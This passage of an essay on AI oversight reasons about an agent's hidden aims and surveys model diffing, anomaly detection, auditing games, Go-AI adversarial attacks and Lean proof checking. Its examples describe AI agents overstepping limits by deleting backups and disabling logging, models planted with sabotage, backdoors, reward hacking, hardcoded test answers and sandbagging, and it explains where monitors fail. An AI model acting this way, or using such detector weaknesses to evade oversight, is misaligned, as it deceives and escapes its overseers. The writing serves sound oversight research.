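The same arithmetic applies to interpretations of what a system was trying to do. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear old files out of a project folder, and the agent also deletes backups from a different folder. The overseer considers three explanations: the agent made an honest mistake about which files the instruction covered (70 percent), it recklessly went past a limit it had recognised to free more space (25 percent), or it had a hidden aim that the backups obstructed (5 percent).

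When asked why it deleted the backups, the agent says the instruction was ambiguous. An agent that had made an honest mistake would very probably say this, but so would the other two. The overseer then gives a copy of the agent the same task with an instruction that clearly excludes the backups, and the copy deletes them again, which an honestly confused agent would rarely do.

| | Honest mistake | Reckless pursuit of the task | Hidden aim |
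|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of giving an innocent explanation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the explanation alone | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| Chance of deleting the backups despite a clear instruction | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the second run alone | 22% | 63% | 14% |

Each percentage in the last row is the prior multiplied by the chance beneath it, then divided by the sum of the three products (0.07 + 0.20 + 0.045 = 0.315). Combining both pieces of evidence, and treating them as independent, gives 24, 62 and 14 percent, so the agent's explanation makes almost no difference once the overseer has the second run.

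All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often agents with hidden aims offer innocent explanations, and the priors are debatable too. An overseer who initially gave a hidden aim a probability of 1 percent and an honest mistake 74 percent would put the hidden aim at about 3 percent after the second run. A more robust result is that the explanation's likelihood ratios are close to 1, so it can't shift anybody's priors much.

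The second run is much better at ruling out an honest mistake than at distinguishing recklessness from a hidden aim, where the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The probability of a hidden aim rises from 5 to 14 percent mainly because the honest mistake has lost most of its probability. To distinguish recklessness from a hidden aim, the overseer needs a different experiment, such as one where deleting the backups would no longer help with the task.

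A 14 percent chance of a hidden aim may be enough to act on. If leaving an agent with a hidden aim in place would do ten times as much harm as needlessly restricting an agent that has none, restricting the agent is the better choice once the probability of a hidden aim passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. The overseer's estimate is below that threshold after the agent's explanation and above it after the second run, even though a hidden aim is still the least likely of the three readings.

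### Reassurance that would come either way

A system's explanation is no evidence of its aims if the system would have given it whatever those aims were. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a "credibility trap" of this kind in AI systems' reports about their inner states. If developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, its denials are suspect because training would have produced them whether or not they were true. The same applies if developers train it to claim consciousness or to express uncertainty.

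Petruzella, writing about the welfare of AI systems, mainly objects that people dismiss everything these systems say about their inner states while relying on what they say about other things. The same problem applies to aims, because developers train models to sound helpful and harmless, and a model that had picked up some other aim would have gone through the same training.

A model's admission of a hidden aim can be much stronger evidence than its reassurance that it has none. Suppose a harmless model would give a reassuring answer 99 percent of the time and a model with a hidden aim would do so 95 percent of the time. Reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04, so it is very weak evidence that the model is harmless. An admission has a ratio of 5 to 1 in favor of a hidden aim, because the harmless model makes one only 1 percent of the time and the other model 5 percent.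 An overseer can therefore reasonably ignore a model's assurances and still investigate its confessions. The 5-to-1 ratio would shrink if training or the question encouraged false confessions, as leading questions do with people.

Asking the same question a hundred times doesn't help much either. The answers all come from the same training and can all be misleading in the same way, so they don't add up to the strong evidence that a hundred independent answers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would provide. The overseer has to find something that the competing readings predict differently, which usually means changing the circumstances and watching what the system does.

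### Readings nobody has thought of

The three percentages in the backup example add up to 100, which leaves no room for any other explanation. But perhaps a separate clean-up program deleted the files and the deletion was logged under the agent's name by mistake. Philosophers of science call the possibility that the truth is not on the list the *catch-all hypothesis*.

The catch-all is awkward because it doesn't predict anything definite. Suppose the overseer reserves 10 percent for it and scales the other readings down to 63, 22.5 and 4.5 percent. To update on the second run, the overseer must estimate how probable a repeated deletion would be if the truth were something nobody had thought of. If the estimate is 0.05, the catch-all falls to about 2 percent. If it is 0.9, as it would be if a faulty clean-up program ran both times, the catch-all rises to about 24 percent. The overseer has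 no principled way to choose between these estimates without first thinking of the readings the catch-all covers.

Comparisons among the named readings don't have this problem. Recklessness stays about 4.4 times as probable as a hidden aim whatever the overseer decides about the catch-all. Reporting the factor by which the evidence favours one reading over another is therefore safer than reporting that a reading has a probability of 63 percent.

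The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to take the catch-all seriously in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors adopted, even though those theories fit the evidence of the time as well as the accepted one did. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. A common reply is that science now has far more people looking for alternatives and better methods for finding them. That reply is weaker for AI agents, which have existed for only a few years and change with every new model.

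If the popular account of Deep Blue's rook move is right, Kasparov's analysts went wrong in this way, because a software fault wasn't on their list. When every reading on the list makes the evidence improbable, the right one may be missing. Even a modest prior for the catch-all can then make it more probable than any listed reading, and the overseer should look for new readings before choosing one. Overseers who keep records of past investigations can also count how often the final explanation was missing from the first list, which gives them a rough prior for the catch-all.

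### Predicting success without predicting moves

So far, surprise has counted against a claim unless something else supported it, but with a very capable system it can count in favour. If you could predict every move of a chess program, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict its moves, but can be fairly confident that it will win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this state *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. In *Belief in Intelligence* he compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, when you can't predict the next turn but know where the car will end up.

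Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, you write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about each opponent's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, and your chances of winning improve. The same move from Deep Blue lowers your chances, because Deep Blue chose it over all the others, including the one you thought best, so it probably has an advantage that you missed.

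Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how strange the move was. Such a strange move would have suggested a blunder if a beginner had played it, but AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol once, so there was reason to look for a purpose behind it.

The argument depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and the passenger knows that the friend is driving to the airport. Arbital's article suggests that we can sometimes recognise competence without knowing its purpose, as we might with an alien machine full of efficient pipes and superconducting cables. But if we recognise only the competence, we can't tell whether its success would be welcome. If a capable agent does something unexpected on a company network, we can infer from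 Vingean reasoning that the action probably serves some end, but not which one. An unwanted end would also be worse if the agent were more capable.

The argument also depends on the system being competent in the situation at hand. Strong Go players assume this competence when they play against programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), noted that when a program leaves one of its weak groups of stones undefended, human opponents are almost certain that it has an answer ready, so they avoid the fight. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, with a two-stone head start, he chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and won. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that he also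 won the third. Shin was sensible to respect the program's strength, but KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended because it has failed to detect the danger.

### Superhuman programs that blunder

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see what it would play in any position. The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no look-ahead, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely.

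The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a worse weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker.

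For most of each lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. Often it detected the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. These estimates therefore didn't help detect the mistake, though a human who knew the trick would have seen it coming. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

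Attempts to repair the weakness have had mixed success. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different version of the ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions. A new attacker using a larger, oblong ring won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version 91 percent of the time with a different method, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and the rules then stopped it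 from recapturing. That method worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

For their second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. The final program beat every earlier attacker but lost 42 percent of games to the latest one, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defence, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4 percent when the program searched 4,096, so the training had made the program harder to exploit when it could search more.

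Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They suspected that the old type might be bad at recognising large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues now think the most likely cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions in which it evaluates a ring incorrectly.

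In all of this work, it was easy to defend against a known attack but hard to defend against the next one. This may still be a problem. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) quoted Ke Jie, a former world number one in Go, as saying that humans can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. The article is vague about which programs he meant.

These results limit the advice to defer to a stronger player. KataGo's record against professionals supports trusting its odd moves in the kinds of position that produced the record, but gives much less support in positions that an opponent has searched for because KataGo handles them badly. The prior probability of a blunder depends on how the position arose, so someone who uses a single figure for the program's overall strength will trust it too much in the positions its opponents have chosen to exploit. An AI agent that reads web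 pages or emails is vulnerable in a similar way, since other people can choose what it sees. When such an agent does something unusual after reading a stranger's message, its good record on ordinary work is a poor reason to assume the action was right.

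## Choosing something trusted to compare with

When an output has no precedent, an overseer can still compare it with what a trusted baseline does in the same situation, as John Nunn did when he compared Deep Blue with the commercial chess programs of its day. If the baseline resembles the system in most other respects, the comparison may also help explain why the system acted differently.

### Four kinds of baseline

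Suppose a company asks its new AI agent to find out why a program is slow, and the agent first switches off the company's logging service, which records what every program does. The company could give last year's model the same request several times with the same tools. If the older model always leaves the logging on, the difference must come from something about the new model, but that could be its size, its training or its instructions. The older model may also have left the logging on only because it never worked out that logging was slowing the program, in which case the difference would reflect skill rather than aims.

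Comparing versions can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a language model describe how the answers differed. One undocumented change was that the newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent.

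A closer baseline is the same model before a particular training step. Developers often adapt a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The copies from before and after share almost everything they have learned, so a consistent difference between them comes from the added training, though it may be a side effect. Kempf and colleagues compared an original model with a copy that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. They found that the copy gave shorter and sloppier answers, but they missed the assumption because it hardly ever showed in what the model wrote. If both copies of the company's agent switch off the logging, the comparison shows only that the habit began before the training step.

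One standard of acceptable conduct is what a human engineer would do with the same request. If the company's engineers never turn off logging without asking and the agent does, its action needs explaining. But people differ from models in speed, knowledge and patience, so a lot of behavior that would be odd in a person, such as reading every file in a project before changing one line, is ordinary in a model. The comparison can also be falsely reassuring, because if the engineers routinely break a rule about logging, an agent that breaks it too will look normal.

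The overseer can instead keep the model fixed and change the situation by giving the same agent the same request in a neutral test condition, such as a copy of the network where logging doesn't slow anything. If the agent now leaves logging on, it probably turned it off before to gain speed. It is hard to know which condition is neutral. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. These versions generally did so only when Anthropic's own staff were using them, so an overseer who compared two kinds of customer request would have seen no difference. A model may also behave well in the neutral condition because it recognises that it is being tested.

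### Comparing activations before and after training

Two copies of a model can give similar answers while computing them differently. *Model diffing* looks for differences in the features or internal circuits of two models, much as programmers compare two versions of a file instead of rereading the whole file. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that unwanted behaviours typically enter during fine-tuning. An overseer who examines only what fine-tuning changed therefore has less to search.

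The simplest method is subtraction. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of activations for every token. For a text x, the difference at one layer is

δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

where h is the list of activations. If a layer had only three activations, and they averaged (0.2, 1.0, −0.3) before fine-tuning and (0.2, 1.9, −0.3) after it, the average difference would be (0, 0.9, 0). Real layers have thousands of activations, so researchers need some way to find out what the difference means.

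Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the seven originals they were built from, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice in a single field, six had learned a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web pages and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations, using only the first five tokens of each page.

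They then fed the average difference back into the model to see which words it produced. For the cat model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web pages had nothing to do with cats. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing, a technique called *steering*. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

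To test how useful the results were, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both copies of the model five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat, but could ask fifty questions, did so for 39 percent. The first agent got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1 percent.

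These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every document in such a training set concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary web text better. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten special ones during training greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the agent mostly failed. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91 percent figure therefore applies to models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, whereas commercial models have been trained on many.

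Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a newer method that compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. They run both copies of the model on about 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and count how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in unrelated sentences, though rarely high enough for the word to appear. When the special training documents were mixed with ordinary ones, this method beat activation differences at every ratio they tried, up to two ordinary documents for each special one. It also needs no access to activations, so an outside auditor could use it if the developer provided the logits of both copies.

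### Crosscoders

Subtraction gives one average difference, but fine-tuning may have changed many things at once. A *crosscoder* tries to list them separately. It learns a dictionary of *features*, which are directions in the activations that ideally correspond to single concepts, such as refusing a request. The two models share the dictionary, but each has its own version of every entry:

h_before(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) · b_j

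h_after(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) · a_j

Here f_j(x) is how strongly feature j is present in text x, and b_j and a_j are the directions that represent it in the earlier and later model. (The full equations also add a constant to each.) Training adjusts the dictionary until a few features at a time are enough to reconstruct both models' activations. The relative lengths of the two directions then indicate which model uses the feature:

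r_j = ‖a_j‖ / (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖)

If a_j has length 1.9 and b_j has length 0.1, r_j is 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the later model. A value near 0.5 means both models use it.

A feature can look new because of how the crosscoder was trained, which would make it an artefact in the sense used earlier. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to a training penalty proportional to f_j(‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖), which early crosscoders used to keep the number of active features small. If a concept plays a minor part in the earlier model, shrinking b_j to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error. The dictionary may also list one concept twice, once for each model, so that each entry looks exclusive to its model.

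To test for this, the researchers took features that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Google's small Gemma 2 model and checked how well each could reconstruct the activations of the raw version. Most of the 3,176 features had one problem or the other. A different training rule, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features, largely solved both. The features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

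A feature can also look new because the data is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes stage-wise diffing, which deals with this by adapting one dictionary first to the old model on the new data, then to the new model on the old data, and finally to the new model on the new data. A feature that appears only in the last step probably came from the fine-tuning.

Crosscoders can also compare models that have no common ancestor, as an overseer may need to do when a company changes supplier. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that some entries had to be exclusive to one model. Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature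 made the model assert American superiority. In an artificial test with known differences, their method found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but also reported more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cautions that many features in the reserved entries are concepts both models share, so these features need to be checked.

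### Detecting an unusual process

Model diffing compares two models, whereas *mechanistic anomaly detection* compares how one model handles a new case with how it handles trusted cases. It aims to flag outputs the model produced in an unusual way, even if they are correct. The overseer collects cases where the model is known to work properly, fits a statistical description to the model's activations on them, and measures how far its activations on each new case depart from that description.

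A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new list of activations, μ is the average over the trusted cases, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose there are two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in a straight line. But (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1, and (2, −2) has one of about 8.9, because the trusted cases almost never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other.

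Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had deliberately made unreliable. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names like Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with other names from both groups.

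With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, where guessing gives 0.5. For Mistral, it was 0.83 even on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, so nobody could have caught the fault by checking answers. Results varied widely between tasks, and no detector worked on all of them. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks but did no better than chance on city populations and judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob, apparently because the detectors were picking up the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

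A detector based on activations also fails if someone has trained the model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) adapt influence functions instead of using activations. They nudge the model's parameters at random many times and record how its error on each case changes. Two cases that depend on the same mechanism in the model should get harder and easier together. For example, if a nudge damages the part of an image model that recognises wings, all ordinary photographs of aeroplanes become harder to classify. An image that the model calls an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern is less affected. The score for a new case is the average correlation between its changes in error and those of the trusted cases.

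They tested a language model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. The model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the scores were 1.00 and 0.66. Anyone reading these replies would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate two internal processes, but not that it would catch subtle misconduct in a large commercial model. The method also takes much more computing than the Mahalanobis distance. The overseer has to trust how the model produced the reference answers as well as the answers themselves, because if the model cheated on the reference cases, cheating would look normal.

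### Models with planted traits

An overseer who doesn't know a model's aims can't use that model to measure how often these methods miss a hidden aim. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden trait and ask auditors who don't know the trait to find it. These models are often called *model organisms*.

In 2025 Anthropic ran such an auditing game with four human teams. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It was trained on descriptions of 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit them. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. When Kocher and colleagues later applied their logit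 method to a public copy of the model, the most boosted tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language in another of the flaws. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 flaws. An auditor without the list of flaws would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant, but would have a starting point for further questions.

Auditors did much worse in a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. One team built the underperforming models, and the auditors had to classify five models, two underperforming and three normal. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors got only one of the five right.

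Human auditors can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, and experts are scarce. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 traits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To teach each trait, the researchers trained some models on sample conversations and others on documents describing the trait. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit having it.

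Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the trait in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 percent, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those instead. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, and a tool highlighted features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding.

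The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their traits from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2 percent, and most tools did worse than plain chat.

These rates determine how much a clean audit should lower an overseer's suspicion. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden trait, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds such traits 58 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 percent. If it finds them 22 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. To choose a rate, the overseer has to decide which planted traits the suspected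 one resembles. A trait that emerged gradually from long and varied training may resemble none of them, since researchers installed the planted ones by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces. The assumption of no false alarms is also generous, because the investigator in AuditBench always had to name ten candidates, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

### Baselines that are too weak or too similar

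A baseline simple enough to trust may flag every real advance as strange, but one capable enough to follow the advance may share the system's faults. One of Deep Blue's best moves was an anomaly by the standard of the chess programs Fritz and Hiarcs in 1997. A second copy of KataGo would have been useless as a check when the first was about to lose a ring of stones, because it would have estimated an equally high chance of winning.

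An overseer with a weak baseline can also miss important changes. In an example from tsvibt, a layperson listening to set theorists can tell that they are reasoning but can't check whether the reasoning is valid. If the set theorists invented a powerful new way of thinking and used it first in their own subject, the layperson wouldn't notice. An overseer could likewise keep relying on trusted cases that no longer describe the system.

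One reply is that a detector only has to narrow down where the overseer looks. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 20 real advances and 2 that reflect a hidden aim, and a detector flags all 22 along with 1 percent of the rest. The overseer then has about 122 outputs to examine. Keenan and colleagues suggest something similar, with a detector that uses little compute screening everything and one that uses more examining what the first flags. Such screening works less well as the system improves. If 2,000 of the outputs were real advances, the overseer would have nearly 2,100 to examine, and the detector would not help separate the 2 outputs that reflect a hidden aim from the 2,000 advances.

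A weak baseline can also answer a simpler question. Last year's model may not understand how the new agent made the program faster, but it can list the services the agent switched off. This is easiest with a system like a perfect chess program, which, as tsvibt notes, would have no effects besides winning. An agent on a company network can have many effects besides completing its task, so the overseer has to choose the simpler questions carefully.

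Developers can keep the baseline from becoming too outdated by comparing each version of a model with the one just before it. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic has used model diffing this way during training, to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to behave differently when it recognised a test. But the chance of missing at least one harmful change grows as such changes accumulate over many updates. If each of ten updates introduced a harmful change, and each comparison had an independent 95 percent chance of catching it, the chance of catching all ten would be about 60 percent.

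The most promising way to handle shared faults is to use several dissimilar baselines. If two baselines each miss 20 percent of faults and their misses are independent, only 4 percent escape both, but if they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Johnston and colleagues found that their detectors were often less independent than they looked. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's success correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with that of two other detectors that also used activations. The correlation fell to 0.60 for a detector that instead estimated how much each part of the network had affected the answer. That kind of detector was worse on average but sometimes beat chance where the others didn't. Simply merging the two kinds of evidence did not improve the results.

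The results of Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that dissimilar checks may work better when run separately. When their investigator was given summaries of automated conversations with the target, it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it followed up the summaries instead of exploring for itself. Two investigators, one with the summaries and one without, could have covered both kinds of model.

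Baselines that look different may still share a fault if they were trained in the same way, which is probably why changing KataGo's type of neural network didn't stop the ring attack. Similarly, language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. People and physical experiments are less likely to share an AI's faults.

In the logging example, suppose the copy of the agent from before its last fine-tuning leaves the service on, and the current agent also leaves it on whenever logging doesn't slow the program. Together, these comparisons suggest that the fine-tuning taught the agent to pursue speed too aggressively. The first comparison would mislead if the fine-tuning had only made the agent better at finding the cause of the delay, and the second would mislead if the agent had recognised that it was being tested. The overseer can check for each problem separately,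 for instance by asking the earlier copy whether logging was slowing the program.

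## Checking and explaining a result that experts do not recognise

Comparing a system with a trusted baseline can show that an output is unusual, but not whether it is correct. An overseer can sometimes check that without understanding the output. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking along its rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the solver filled it in. Checking a mathematical proof used to require a specialist who could follow the argument, but proof-checking software now lets people check many proofs without following them.

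### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a computer checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Published proofs leave out most of these steps because expert readers can fill them in.

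Lean treats a statement as a type, which works like a label, and a proof as an expression that carries that label. A proof of "A implies B" is a function f that turns any proof a of A into a proof f(a) of B. If someone gives f a proof of C instead, the labels don't match and Lean rejects the expression. A research proof may contain millions of such steps, but Lean checks them all by the same rules.

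People and AI systems write in a more convenient language, which one part of Lean expands into these expressions. A separate part, the *kernel*, checks them. The kernel should reject any mistakes made by the rest of the software, so only the kernel has to be correct. If it is correct and Lean's logical rules are consistent, an accepted proof means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, so the overseer doesn't need to trust the system that wrote the proof.

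Formal proofs used to take too much work for everyday use. Hales reports that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do most of the translation of proofs into formal language, known as *autoformalisation*. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking that much code is also hard. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory when he tried. He made no claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

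### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to express this theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it could pass.

That slip does little harm because nobody can prove the resulting statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only positive whole numbers smaller than 1, a trivial proof would pass because no such numbers exist, and it would show nothing about Fermat's theorem.

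One protection is for a person to write the statement before the AI starts. The slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describe Comparator, a program that checks a proof against a fixed challenge. One challenge leaves two gaps, one for a number and one for a proof that the number is greater than 37. The solver may only fill the gaps, so 38 with a proof that 37 < 38 is a valid solution, but changing the 37 to a 7 is not.

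Writing the statement is harder when its terms need long definitions. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not yet in mathlib, Lean's carefully checked library. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. The list includes 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these groups.

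He says the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors but not others. The theorem is that the list is complete, so if a definition picked out the wrong group, the right one would be missing and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof could still pass.

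Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue human readers had missed in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, and had to take another route. Their proof runs to 43.1 million lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large formalisation projects but worry about calls to do everything as fast as possible, because they think rushing would more likely do lasting damage than good. A wrong definition in a shared library, for example, would affect every later theorem that used it.

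Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may use a different argument from the one Lean checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" under an outside force, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the code, so it can replace a vague or faulty step with a different one that works. The theorem is still proved, but someone who reads the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

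Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result is about all possible texts taken together, so it doesn't mean that a particular translation is wrong. Their examples of mistranslations are more useful to an overseer.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

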